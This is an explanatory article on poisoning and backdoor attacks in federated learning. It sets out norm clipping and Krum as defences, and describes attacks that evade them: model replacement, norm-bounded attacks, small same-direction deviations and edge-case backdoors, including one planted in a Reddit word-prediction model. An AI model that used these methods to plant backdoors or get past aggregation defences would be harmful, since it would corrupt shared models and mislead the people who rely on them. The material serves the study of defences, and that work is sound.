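# Bounding the direction, not just the size, of model updates against poisoning attacks

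## Updates, clipping and poisoning

In a poisoning attack, someone contributes training examples or part of the training computation, designed to make the finished machine-learning model fail or misbehave in a way that suits the attacker. Attackers have this opportunity because developers rarely produce all their training data themselves. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, note that the scale of modern tasks often forces practitioners to use unvetted sources.

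Training changes a model through many small updates, and a common defence against poisoning limits the size of each one. An attacker can still choose the update's direction. Since about 2018, researchers have found attacks that stay within these limits and have built defences that account for direction as well as size.

### The training step

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Write θ for the whole list of them. A loss L(θ) measures how bad the network's predictions are on some set of examples, and the gradient g of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the parameters the other way:

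θ′ = θ − ηg

Here η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. Calculating the gradient over a whole dataset takes a lot of compute, so trainers usually draw a small random batch of examples at each step and average their gradients. Each example in the batch, poisoned or not, adds one vector to the average.

The vector that a step adds to the parameters is the update, u. In plain gradient descent u = −ηg. *GRACE* (2026), a paper on selecting reasoning data for language models, gives the standard derivation of what a small update does to a loss. To first order, the change is the inner product of the gradient and the update:

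L(θ + u) − L(θ) ≈ g · u = g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + …

Suppose the gradient of the loss is (2, 1). The update (−0.02, −0.01) lowers the loss by about 0.05, (0.02, 0.01) raises it by about the same amount, and (−0.01, 0.02) leaves it roughly unchanged. All three updates have the same length, so their effects differ only because of their direction.

An update that points downhill is sure to lower the loss only if it is small. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) gives the second-order term in the expansion of the loss, ½uᵀHu, where u is the update and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Doubling an update doubles the first-order term but quadruples this one, so a long enough update can raise the loss even when it points downhill. For example, the loss 50x² has a gradient of 10 at x = 0.1. A step of −0.3 has the right sign, but it moves x to −0.2 and raises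 the loss from 0.5 to 2. A limit on length therefore has some value of its own, because it keeps updates small enough that pointing downhill is enough to lower the loss.

### A round of federated learning

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train one model together without handing over their data. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method, which was developed at Google for phones, where the useful data (typed messages, photos) is also the most private. In each round, a central server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters w. Each chosen client runs gradient descent on its own data, often for several passes, and returns the result. The server averages the results and starts the next round.

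Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, write the averaging in terms of updates. If client k holds nₖ examples and sends the update uₖ, the new parameters are

w′ = w + η · (Σ nₖuₖ) / (Σ nₖ)

where the sums run over the clients in the round and η is now the server's own learning rate. With η = 1, a client with 100 examples that sends (4, 0) and a client with 300 that sends (0, 4) together move the model by (1, 3).

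Whether averaging two networks works can depend on whether they started from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks, each on its own 600 images, and averaged their parameters. The average was poor when the two networks had started from different random parameters. When they had started from the same ones, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Clients in a federated round always start from the same parameters, so they meet the condition under which averaging worked.

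A client's update is the sum of many gradient steps, and the server receives only the total. The averaging formula doesn't limit the update's length, so a client that multiplies its update by a hundred has a hundred times the influence on the result.

### Clipping

The norm of an update, ‖u‖, is its length: the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing an update by its norm leaves a vector of length 1, its direction. Any nonzero update is the product of the two:

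u = ‖u‖ · (u/‖u‖)

The update (6, 8) has norm 10 and direction (0.6, 0.8).

Clipping changes the first factor and leaves the second alone. Given a norm cap M, the largest norm that a defence allows, it replaces u by

u · min(1, M/‖u‖)

With M = 5, clipping multiplies the update (6, 8) by 5/10 to give (3, 4), which has half the length and the same direction, (0.6, 0.8). Clipping leaves an update already shorter than 5 unchanged. The opposite update, (−6, −8), becomes (−3, −4) and also passes. Because the multiplier is always positive, clipping cannot change the sign of g · u. An update that would have raised the loss to first order still raises it after clipping, which can only reduce the size of the increase.

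Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed clipping to control exploding gradients, which can grow so large that one step ruins a training run, rather than to defend against attacks. Clipping shrinks a gradient without changing its direction, which is an advantage for that purpose because a gradient that hasn't been poisoned points in a useful direction. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes clipping as almost standard in training large language models.

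It matters a good deal which vector the trainer clips. There are three candidates:

- One example's gradient. The trainer clips each example separately and then averages. DP-SGD, a training algorithm designed for privacy, works this way.
- A batch gradient. The trainer averages first and clips the average once. Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, describe the usual practice for batches processed in several pieces: clip only after the last piece is in.
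- A client's update. The server clips what each client sends, then averages across clients.

*How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three one-dimensional gradients, 4, −1 and −1, and a cap of 1. Their average is 2/3, which is under the cap, so clipping the batch gradient changes nothing. Clipping each example's gradient before averaging reduces the 4 to 1 and makes the average −1/3, which reverses the direction of the update even though each gradient keeps its own direction.

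Per-example clipping helps if an attacker planted the 4, because it stops one poisoned example from outweighing two clean ones. If the 4 came from a rare but genuine case, clipping lets the other two outweigh the most informative example. The same is true of clipping client updates. Gaponov and colleagues also prove that when the individual gradients lie close to their mean, the average of the clipped gradients is nearly a scaled-down copy of the true average, so its direction changes little. When no one is attacking, the choice between per-batch and per-example clipping may matter less than the example suggests. *DataGuard* (2026), a paper on hardware for private training, reports that both can reach similar accuracy, though per-batch clipping needs more rounds of communication and per-example clipping needs larger caps.

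### Measuring direction

The usual measure of agreement between two directions is cosine similarity, the inner product divided by both norms:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The vectors (6, 8) and (10, 0) have an inner product of 60 and norms of 10, so their cosine is 60/(10 × 10) = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. Clipping (6, 8) to (3, 4) leaves the cosine at 0.6. To first order, an update u changes the loss by ‖g‖ ‖u‖ cos(g, u), where g is the gradient of the loss, so a norm cap limits the harm through ‖u‖ but doesn't limit the cosine. A defence that uses the cosine needs a reference direction to compare updates with, such as the gradient on data the defender trusts.

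Two random vectors in the space of a network's parameters practically never have a cosine as large as 0.6, though two on a plane easily can. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, derives the typical size of the cosine from a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions. Its squared coordinates sum to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. If the axes are turned so that the second vector lies along the first axis, the cosine between the two is the random vector's first coordinate, whose typical size is 1/√d. For a million dimensions that is 0.001, an angle within a tenth of a degree of 90, and the textbook's tail bound puts the chance of a cosine beyond ±0.01 below one in a hundred trillion. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) derives the same 1/√d scale for a wider class of random vectors, those with independent coordinates that average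 to zero.

The larger of the two digit-recognition networks in McMahan and colleagues' experiments had 1,663,370 parameters, so two random vectors in its parameter space typically have a cosine of about 0.0008 in magnitude. Real updates are not random, since clients start from the same model and learn related tasks, but the random case gives a baseline. A cosine of 0.1 between two clients' updates is far more agreement than chance would produce, even though it looks small. The baseline also shows how much room an attacker has, because nearly every direction in such a space is almost perpendicular to any reference direction the defender picks.

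### Kinds of poisoning

Poisoning attacks differ in what the attacker controls. In data poisoning, the attacker changes or adds training examples, and the victim's training procedure turns them into gradients. Hong and colleagues stress that the attacker can therefore influence the gradients but cannot set them directly. In update poisoning, the attacker controls a client in federated learning and can send the server any vector. *FL-CLEANER* (2025) makes the same distinction between indirect and direct manipulation but calls the direct kind "model poisoning", the more common name. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of attacks and defences, classes an attack as hybrid if a client trains on poisoned data and then also manipulates the training or the resulting update.

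Some attacks try to make the model useless by lowering its overall accuracy. A simple example in Zhang and colleagues' survey is sign flipping, in which a malicious client computes an honest update and sends it with every sign reversed, possibly multiplied by some factor. Without that factor, the reversed update has a cosine of −1 with the honest one but the same length, so a norm cap that doesn't clip the honest update won't clip the reversed one either.

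Other attacks plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses, while accuracy on other inputs stays high. Sun and colleagues give the examples of an image classifier that labels certain green cars as birds but gets other cars right, and a text model that suggests a particular restaurant after the phrase "my favorite restaurant is". The chosen inputs often carry a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of an image. The usual measure is the attack success rate (sometimes called backdoor accuracy), the share of the chosen inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

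The first-order formula helps to explain why backdoors are hard to notice. One loss measures the model's error on ordinary inputs, and another measures how far the model is from doing what the attacker wants. An update can sharply reduce the attacker's loss while being nearly perpendicular to the gradient of the ordinary loss, so ordinary accuracy hardly changes. With a million dimensions, there are many such directions. An attack on overall accuracy is easier to notice because it lowers a number the trainer is already watching.

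The practical damage from either kind of attack is less settled. *FL-CLEANER* cites findings that an attack on overall accuracy often needs only one unprotected round to succeed, but that later honest rounds easily overwrite a backdoor if the attacker controls few clients with unrepresentative data. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, similarly reports the counterargument that averaging over many clients may dilute data poisoning with false labels until it has little effect.

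### Honest disagreement, and who can see what

In federated learning, one user's data does not represent the population, and some users have far more data than others. McMahan and colleagues treat these differences as a defining property of the setting. The handwritten digits in Sun and colleagues' experiments, for example, come from 3,383 people, with roughly 100 images each in that person's own handwriting. Such differences between honest clients, meaning clients that follow the procedure on their own unpoisoned data, are called heterogeneity. If each client instead held a random sample of all the data, its gradient would on average equal the gradient for the whole dataset, and an update that pointed elsewhere would be suspicious.

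Heterogeneity makes honest updates point in different directions, which is the main difficulty for any defence based on direction. A strict check throws out honest clients with unusual data, often the ones whose data the model most lacks, but loosening it leaves room for malicious updates. The mimic attack, listed by Zhang and colleagues, needs no unusual direction because the malicious clients all copy one honest client's update. That client then counts several times over, and the others count for less.

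What a defender can do about any of this depends on what it can read.

| Setting | What the defender can read | What the attacker controls | What the attacker can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central training on collected data | Every example, and each example's gradient if the trainer computes it separately | Some of the examples | Its own examples; in the worst case also the model and the other data |
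| Federated learning | Each client's update, but no client's data | The data, training and updates of its own clients | The current parameters in each round it joins; in the worst case also honest clients' updates |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | Only the combined result of the updates | The same as in ordinary federated learning | The same as in ordinary federated learning |

Researchers deliberately assume the worst cases in the last column, because testing a defence against an attacker who knows less than a real attacker might gives only weak evidence that it works. Hong and colleagues test their defence against attackers who know the training data, the learning algorithm and the model's parameters. In the federated setting, Zhang and colleagues separate attacks that need only the attacker's own training results, such as sign flipping, from stronger ones in which the attacker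 eavesdrops on honest updates or coordinates several clients. Some of the stronger attacks also require knowledge of the server's aggregation rule, the formula it uses to combine updates.

The server has less information about each client than the table suggests. Sun and colleagues estimate that a realistic phone deployment has ten million or more clients, with 100 to 1,000 taking part in each round. Even with 1,000 per round, a given client would take part about once in 10,000 rounds, so the server has little chance to learn what that client's updates normally look like. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that protects clients' privacy by hiding individual updates from the server, removes even that chance. A server that receives only the combined result cannot by itself clip one client's update or compute its cosine similarity with another vector.

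## Capping the length of updates, 2017–2019

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a plain average gives no protection against even one dishonest participant. In their setting, several machines, called workers, each compute a gradient on a random sample of the data, and a server combines the results. Some workers may be Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a machine that can behave in any way, whether it is faulty or under an attacker's control.

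The proof covers every linear aggregation rule, meaning any rule that multiplies each incoming vector by a fixed nonzero number and adds up the products. The average of n vectors is the case where each of those numbers is 1/n. Suppose worker n is the attacker and wants the average to equal some vector t. It sends

vₙ = n·t − (v₁ + … + vₙ₋₁)

An attacker who knows what the other workers sent can send a vector that cancels theirs and makes the average exactly t, the attacker's target. If two honest workers send (1, 0) and (1, 0.2), an attacker who wants the average to be (−1, 0) sends (−5, −0.2). Blanchard and colleagues allow the attacker this knowledge as a worst case.

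The attacker must also be able to send a vector of any length. The example vector is about five times as long as either honest vector, and the term n·t grows with the number of workers. If the server clips every vector to a norm cap M before averaging, its rule is no longer linear and the proof doesn't apply. One worker can then contribute at most M/n to the average. Blanchard and colleagues instead looked for a rule that compares the vectors with one another.

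### Krum

One simple rule of this type picks the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. It withstands one attacker but not two. The mean of a set of vectors minimizes the sum of squared distances to them, so one attacker can drag the mean far away while the other sends that mean. For example, suppose the gradients have a single coordinate, five honest workers send 7, 9, 10, 11 and 15, and the attackers send −100 and −8. The mean of all seven is −8, so the server picks −8, which has the wrong sign.

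The rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, Krum, ignores distant vectors when it scores each candidate. Given n vectors, of which at most f come from attackers, the server does the following:

1. For each vector, it computes the squared distance to every other vector.
2. It adds up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances to get the vector's score.
3. It uses the vector with the lowest score as the whole update and discards the rest.

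In the example n is 7 and f is 2, so each vector's score is the sum of its squared distances to the three nearest vectors. The vector 9 has the lowest score, 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. The attacker's −8 scores 225 + 289 + 324 = 838, and the −100 has no effect because it isn't among the three nearest neighbours of any other vector.

An attacker can still get its own vector chosen, but only by placing it close to honest ones. Blanchard and colleagues use this to prove a guarantee that concerns direction as well as size. Let g be the true gradient and F the vector that Krum picks. If n is greater than 2f + 2 and the honest gradients are accurate enough, the average of F over the randomness in the data satisfies

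E[F] · g ≥ (1 − sin α) ‖g‖²

for some angle α below 90 degrees. The inner product is positive, so to first order a small step against F lowers the loss on average.

The accuracy condition is demanding. Let s be the typical distance (the root mean square) between an honest gradient and g. Then sin α = c·s/‖g‖, where

c² = 2 · (n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2))

For 20 workers and 4 attackers, c is about 9.5, so the guarantee holds only if honest gradients typically lie within about a tenth of ‖g‖ of the true gradient. Larger batches help, since quadrupling the batch size halves s. But g shrinks as training approaches a minimum, while the sampling noise may not, so at some point the condition fails. For training as a whole, Blanchard and colleagues therefore prove only that the parameters reach a region where the loss is almost flat.

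The conference version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), presents Krum as the first provably Byzantine-resilient algorithm for distributed gradient descent. Practitioners often prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the best-scoring vectors and so uses more of the honest workers' updates. *Byzantine Machine Learning*, by Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), gives what they describe as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, along with tighter bounds for Krum.

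All of this assumes that honest gradients scatter around one common value, but in federated learning with heterogeneous clients they do not. A rule such as Krum, which keeps a single client's update, then discards most of what the others have learned. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared aggregation rules in the absence of attacks, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, divided unevenly among 1,000 clients. Plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy, MultiKrum 86.2% and Krum 46.9%.

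### Model replacement

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed a practical way to exploit the weakness of averaging to plant a backdoor. A malicious client that only trains on backdoored examples achieves little, because averaging dilutes its update. Their attacker instead trains a complete model x that does the main task well and contains the backdoor, then calculates the update that will make the server's next model equal to x.

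With m clients holding equal amounts of data and a server learning rate η, the averaging formula becomes

w′ = w + (η/m) · (u₁ + … + uₘ)

Setting w′ = x and solving for the attacker's update uₘ gives

uₘ = (m/η)(x − w) − (u₁ + … + uₘ₋₁)

With η = 1 this is the construction of Blanchard and colleagues again, with t = x − w. A federated client usually can't see the other updates, but it can do without them. When the model is close to convergence, what remains in the honest updates is mostly the peculiarities of each client's data, and these largely cancel in the sum. The attacker drops the sum and sends

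uₘ ≈ (m/η)(x − w)

The boost factor, m/η, cancels the server's later division. It was 100 in the experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, where the server divides by the total number of clients instead of the number in the round. An attacker who doesn't know the right factor can raise it each round until the backdoor appears, and factors below the full value also worked well.

They tested the attack on two tasks. On CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and 10 in each round, the attacker wanted the model to label certain cars, such as green ones or ones with racing stripes, as birds. The other task was word prediction, with a model trained on the posts of some 83,000 Reddit users. There the attacker wanted the model to end certain sentences with chosen words, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". A single malicious client in a single round raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100%, after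 which it gradually declined. Accuracy on the main task didn't suffer. When the attacker could take part repeatedly, controlling 1% of the CIFAR-10 clients worked as well as controlling 20% and only poisoning their data.

Boosting multiplies the length of x − w without changing its direction. The attacker can partly compensate by training with a low learning rate, which keeps x close to w, but the update usually still stands out. At a boosting factor of 80, the word-prediction backdoors for which Bagdasaryan and colleagues report norms needed updates of length 27 to 90, depending on how common the trigger and target words were. Their own clipping tests used a cap of 15.

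Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that Krum, though meant to reject updates that stand out, makes the attack easier. In a simulated round with 1,000 clients, the honest updates were widely scattered. An attacker controlling a tiny fraction of the clients could submit backdoored models close to the current one, in the most crowded region, and Krum was very likely to pick one of them. Because Krum doesn't average the updates, the attacker didn't need to boost its own to keep it from being diluted.

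A norm cap limits how much an attacker can boost an update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested one, combined with random noise, in rounds of 1,000 clients. Their attackers knew the cap and scaled their updates to fit just under it. Some backdoors still worked when 50 of the clients were malicious. Caps low enough and noise strong enough to stop the backdoors also greatly reduced the word predictor's accuracy, and the researchers concluded that this loss was too large to justify the defence.

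### The EMNIST experiments

Sun and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion a year later. They ran their experiments on EMNIST digits handwritten by 3,383 people. Each round, the server picked 30 clients, and each client trained a small convolutional network for five passes over its own images.

The backdoor was meant to make the model read 7s as 1s, but only 7s handwritten by certain target users. Since everyone writes differently, having more target users meant the attacker had more to teach the model, which made the attack harder. The main experiments used 30 target users, or about 300 images. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had given images with the backdoor feature only to the attacker, but Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled images from the target users, so that honest training could repair some of the damage.

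Without a defence, the attack's success depended largely on the share of clients the attacker controlled, and the attack weakened once that share fell below 1%. Sun and colleagues tested norm caps under conditions that favoured the attacker, with one malicious client in every round, or 3.3% of participants.

The norm-bounded attack is a better method than boosting a backdoored model and letting the server clip the update. Clipping would leave the new model only part of the way along the straight line from the current model w to the backdoored model x, and a model at that point may not contain the backdoor. The norm-bounded attack looks for a backdoored model that is already close enough to w. Let β be the boost factor and M the cap on the update's norm. Starting from w, the attacker trains on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples. If the result is farther than M/β from w, the attacker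 pulls it back to that distance. The attacker repeats these steps several times, then multiplies the difference from w by β and sends the result as its update. This update has norm at most M, so clipping does not change it.

β is 30 when 30 clients hold equal amounts of data. Sun and colleagues tried caps of 3, 5 and 10, which limited the attacker's search to backdoored models within 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33 of the current one, respectively. A cap of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on the main task, but a cap of 5 did not stop it.

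The cap of 3 did little harm because it shortened few honest updates, 90% of which had norms below 2 in most rounds. But such a loose cap also let the attacker send an update at least 1.5 times as long as nearly all honest ones, in any direction. On this task, that was not enough to maintain a backdoor against 29 honest clients.

For the cap of 5, Sun and colleagues also had the server add a small random number, drawn from a Gaussian distribution, to every parameter after clipping and averaging. This weakened the backdoor further and did little harm to ordinary accuracy. The combination of clipping and noise comes from privacy research. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) clips each user's update because nothing else bounds its length, then adds noise to the total so that the finished model reveals little about any one user. Meaningful privacy takes a lot of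 noise, but Sun and colleagues needed only enough to disturb the backdoor, and called the result weak differential privacy. It plausibly works because honest clients correct the noise's effect on the main task in every round, while only the attacker repairs the backdoor.

They offer no method for choosing the cap or the amount of noise. The amount of noise they used is also unclear, since the text gives 0.025 as the variance and the figure gives it as the standard deviation. If the figure is right, the standard deviation was about a sixth of what the text implies.

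The two papers' results are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. If a fraction a of the clients in a round is malicious, together they can move the average by up to a·M under a cap of M, so 5% of the clients can move it further than 3.3% can under the same cap. Honest updates also counteracted the backdoors less in the word-prediction experiments, because few honest users would have typed the trigger sentences. The accuracy lost to a cap depends on how far honest updates exceed it, which will vary from task to task.

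### Rejecting or clipping

A server could also discard updates longer than the cap, M, instead of shortening them. Sun and colleagues point out that this makes no difference against an attacker who knows M. Such an attacker sends updates no longer than M so that the server does not discard them. Clipping leaves it the same choice of updates, because the server shortens any longer one to a vector of length M in the same direction, which the attacker could have sent itself.

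Rejection discards an honest client's update if unusual data made it too long, whereas clipping shortens the update but keeps its direction. If rejection gives no extra protection against the attacker, clipping is the better choice.

Keeping the cap secret, or varying it at random, would help only somewhat. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe two ways to estimate a hidden cap. An attacker with several clients can make one client's updates longer each round until the server bans it. An attacker can also train models on ordinary and difficult inputs to measure how long honest updates become. The cap has to lie near the top of that range to avoid rejecting most honest clients.

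### How far the result carries

Sun and colleagues wrote that their attack may not be the best available in a single round, and that an attacker might directly construct the most harmful update that fits under the cap, without boosting anything. An attacker who expects to take part in many rounds might also plan across them. The attacker in these experiments took part in every round but optimised each update separately. Because the cap applies to each round separately, small changes can accumulate. Under a cap of 3 with 30 clients, a single attacker can move the model by at most 0.1 per round, but a hundred such moves in the same direction add up to 10 if honest training doesn't reverse them.

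Later attackers also chose their backdoors more carefully. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) uses edge cases, which are inputs so unusual that honest clients rarely train on anything like them.

*BackFed*, a benchmark by Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), found that clipping stopped attackers who boosted their updates but was much less effective against those who didn't. It compared a range of attacks and defences under common conditions, with an attacker who controlled 10% of the clients. When all the malicious clients took part in a single round and boosted their updates, as in model replacement, clipping reduced the attack success rate from 99.4% to 0.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.6% to 0.5% on handwritten characters. In the other tests, malicious clients trained on poisoned data whenever the server picked them, over 300 rounds, and didn't boost their updates, so clipping had little to remove.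 For a simple trigger pattern, the success rate on handwritten characters was 65.2% without a defence and 66.9% with clipping. On CIFAR-10, clipping reduced it only from 58.2% to 48.9%.

Krum's results on CIFAR-10 were roughly the opposite. It cut the repeated attack's success rate to 5.1%, but the boosted attack still succeeded 75.8% of the time. Dao and colleagues explain that boosted updates are far from the honest ones but close to one another, and Krum selects updates that have close neighbours.

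Even so, a norm cap has advantages over the more elaborate rules. It takes very little computation, since the server computes one norm per update and the work grows in proportion to the number of clients. Krum compares every pair of updates. With 5,000 clients in a round, which Shejwalkar and colleagues take as an upper figure for real deployments, it must make about 12.5 million comparisons of vectors that may each have millions of entries. A cap also needs no clean dataset on the server. It requires only that most honest updates have moderate lengths, which can be true even when their directions have little in common. In the CIFAR-10 comparison where Krum lost almost 40 points of accuracy, clipping matched plain averaging at 86.6%.

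Servers that use secure aggregation can't clip individual updates because those updates are hidden from them. Sun and colleagues suggest that clients could attach a range proof, which is cryptographic evidence that a hidden update is within the cap, though efficient versions were still a research problem.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a cap is enough for many deployments. They studied attacks that aim to lower overall accuracy, and their main objection to earlier work was that it assumed attackers control too many clients. A quarter of the installations of Google's phone keyboard, for example, would be about 250 million devices. They consider 0.1% a realistic upper limit for attackers who poison data and 0.01% for those who take over the client software and send arbitrary updates. Their strongest attack trains the model to do badly and scales the resulting update to exactly the length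 of the cap. Even with 1% of clients malicious, this and the other attacks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on all three datasets when the server clipped updates. Over 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious, the accuracy loss under clipping stayed below 5%, and there was none under MultiKrum.

The two studies most favorable to norm caps are not fully independent, because Peter Kairouz of Google co-wrote both. The later one also does not cover backdoors.

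## Attacks that stay under the cap, 2019–2022

A norm cap limits how far attackers can move the model in one round, but they can still push it in the same direction every round. Their success therefore depends largely on whether honest training undoes those changes between rounds.

### The attackers' budget

Suppose n clients with equal amounts of data take part in a round, and attackers control f of them. The server clips every update to norm M and adds the average to the model. A sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together, so the attackers' contribution satisfies

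‖(u₁ + … + u_f)/n‖ ≤ fM/n

They reach this limit by all sending the same vector of length M, which can point anywhere.

In the earlier example of one attacker among 30 clients under a cap of 3, 100 pushes of 0.1 in one direction could move the model by 10 if nothing counteracted them. Pushes in random directions would partly cancel. The squared length of their sum would on average equal the sum of their squared lengths, 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the model would end up about 1 away. Keeping to one direction multiplies the distance moved by the square root of the number of rounds, which is 10 here and 100 after 10,000 rounds.

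The same arithmetic applies within a round. If 27 honest clients send updates of length 2, all at right angles to one another, and three attackers each send the same vector of length 3, the honest clients together move the average by 2 × √27/30, or about 0.35, and the attackers move it by 0.3. Real honest updates are more aligned than this, but mainly in directions that matter for the ordinary task. They may contribute almost nothing in a direction that has little to do with that task.

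The budget counts only what the attackers add directly. In *SparseFed*, Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) write it as pL, where p is the attackers' share of clients and L is the cap. They point out that small changes can also compound. If attackers shift the model early in training, honest clients compute different gradients in every later round. The final model can therefore end up further from its unpoisoned version than the sum of the attackers' contributions, or nearer if honest training pulls it back.

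### Small deviations in a shared direction

Early robust aggregation rules looked for outliers, assuming that an attacker must send a vector far from the honest ones to do damage. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that attackers can do damage while staying close to the honest vectors. The attackers all send the same vector, with every parameter within z standard deviations of the honest workers' mean, for some small z. Because the workers hold random samples of one dataset, the attackers can estimate the mean and standard deviations from their own samples, without seeing anyone else's data.

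Such a vector is not unusually long. If it deviates from the honest mean by z standard deviations in every parameter, its distance from that mean is z times the typical distance of an honest vector, so at z = 1 the two distances are about equal. But the honest deviations point in different directions and largely cancel in the average, while the attackers' deviations are identical and add up. Baruch and colleagues give an example in which 24% of workers deviate by 1.5 standard deviations, which shifts the average by 0.24 × 1.5 = 0.36 standard deviations in every parameter. In their setup of 51 workers, the random deviations of the 39 honest ones would typically shift it by only about 0.12.

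Krum, which picks the vector closest to its neighbours, does worse than averaging. The average squared distance between two honest vectors is 2s². The average squared distance between an honest vector and a malicious one is (1 + z²)s², which is also 2s² when z = 1. But the malicious vectors are identical, so the distance between them is zero. With 10 attackers among 51 workers, Krum adds up each vector's 39 smallest squared distances, which gives roughly 78s² for an honest vector and 60s² for a malicious one. Krum picks the vector with the lowest sum, so it tends to pick a malicious one.

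Baruch and colleagues tested two other rules. Trimmed mean handles each parameter separately and averages only the values nearest the median. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select a set of vectors, then applies trimmed mean to them. On CIFAR-10, their network reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The table gives results for two attacks. The first targeted overall accuracy, with 20% of workers malicious and z = 1. The second planted a backdoor triggered by a bright square in the corner of the image, with 24% of workers malicious and z = 0.2.

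| Aggregation rule | Accuracy lost to the first attack | Backdoor success rate | Ordinary accuracy with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% | 51.9% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% | 52.5% |

The losses in the second column must be relative, since accuracy can't fall 66 points from 59.6%. Plain averaging did best on every measure because it diluted the attackers' vectors with everyone else's. But a server can't safely use plain averaging alone. Baruch and colleagues suggest that the attackers could assign one worker to send an enormous vector in case the server does, though a norm cap would block this.

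They didn't test averaging with a cap, but one of their results suggests it would not be enough. On handwritten digits, with z = 1 and more weight on the backdoor in the attackers' training, plain averaging let the backdoor through 100% of the time while ordinary accuracy stayed at 95.6%. The attackers' updates were about as far from the mean as honest ones, so a cap loose enough to leave honest updates unchanged would probably have left the attackers' unchanged too.

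*Fall of Empires*, by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), describes an attack that controls direction more explicitly. The attackers send the honest mean multiplied by a small negative number, −ε, to give the server's result a negative inner product with the true gradient. Suppose five honest workers send the one-dimensional gradients 4, 3, 1, −1 and −2, whose mean is 1, and two attackers both send −0.1. Krum selects −0.1 because it has the lowest score, 2.02, compared with 2.62 for the honest −1. The server then takes a tiny step in the wrong direction and discards all the honest gradients. No cap on size would catch this, because the malicious vectors are the shortest in the round.

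Plain averaging is harder to reverse. If a fifth of the workers are malicious, ε must exceed 4 before the average changes sign. A cap of M prevents this only if the honest mean is longer than M/4. When honest updates point in different directions, their mean can be much shorter than any one of them, so attackers can sometimes reverse the average even when the cap is set at the length of a typical honest update.

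### Backdoors on rare inputs

The calculation of 10 units in 100 rounds assumed that no other updates counteract the attacker's. That is unrealistic for an attack on overall accuracy, since every honest client trains against it in every round. It can be much closer to true for a backdoor if honest clients don't hold the inputs that the backdoor affects.

*Attack of the Tails* is about such inputs. It defines an edge-case set as a set of inputs that each have probability at most p under the distribution of normal data, where p is small but not zero, because inputs that could never occur are easier to detect. The researchers taught an image classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, a digit classifier to read 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s, and a sentiment classifier to label positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. A good model would normally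 get these inputs right, but the standard datasets contain few or none of them.

To test whether the attack depended on the edge-case inputs being rare, they gave some of those inputs to honest clients with the correct labels. On all five tasks, the attack worked best when the attacker held all of the inputs and weakened as honest clients received more, though it was still fairly strong when honest clients held half. Their explanation is that honest training on these inputs erases the backdoor. When honest clients have none of them, the honest gradient is unlikely to point against the attacker's direction.

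The paper's main theorem describes a change to the network that ordinary data cannot detect. Take one layer with parameter matrix W, and let x be the vector that an example feeds into it. The theorem constructs a change Δ to W such that Δx = 0 for every ordinary example, so the layer's output on ordinary data stays exactly the same. On edge-case inputs, Δ has the same effect as an adversarial perturbation, a small alteration to an input that makes a network misclassify it. If perturbations of size at most ε suffice for m edge-case inputs, then

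‖Δ‖ ≤ ε√m/ρ

where ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix whose rows are the layer's inputs for all the examples. A network that is vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations is then also vulnerable to a backdoor that needs only a small change in its parameters.

The theorem holds for fully connected networks, and only if the layer's input vectors are linearly independent, which is impossible when there are more examples than the layer has inputs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the last layer of the network trained on it takes 512 inputs. The theorem is better read as an explanation of why backdoors can require only small changes to a model's weights than as a proof about the networks in the experiments.

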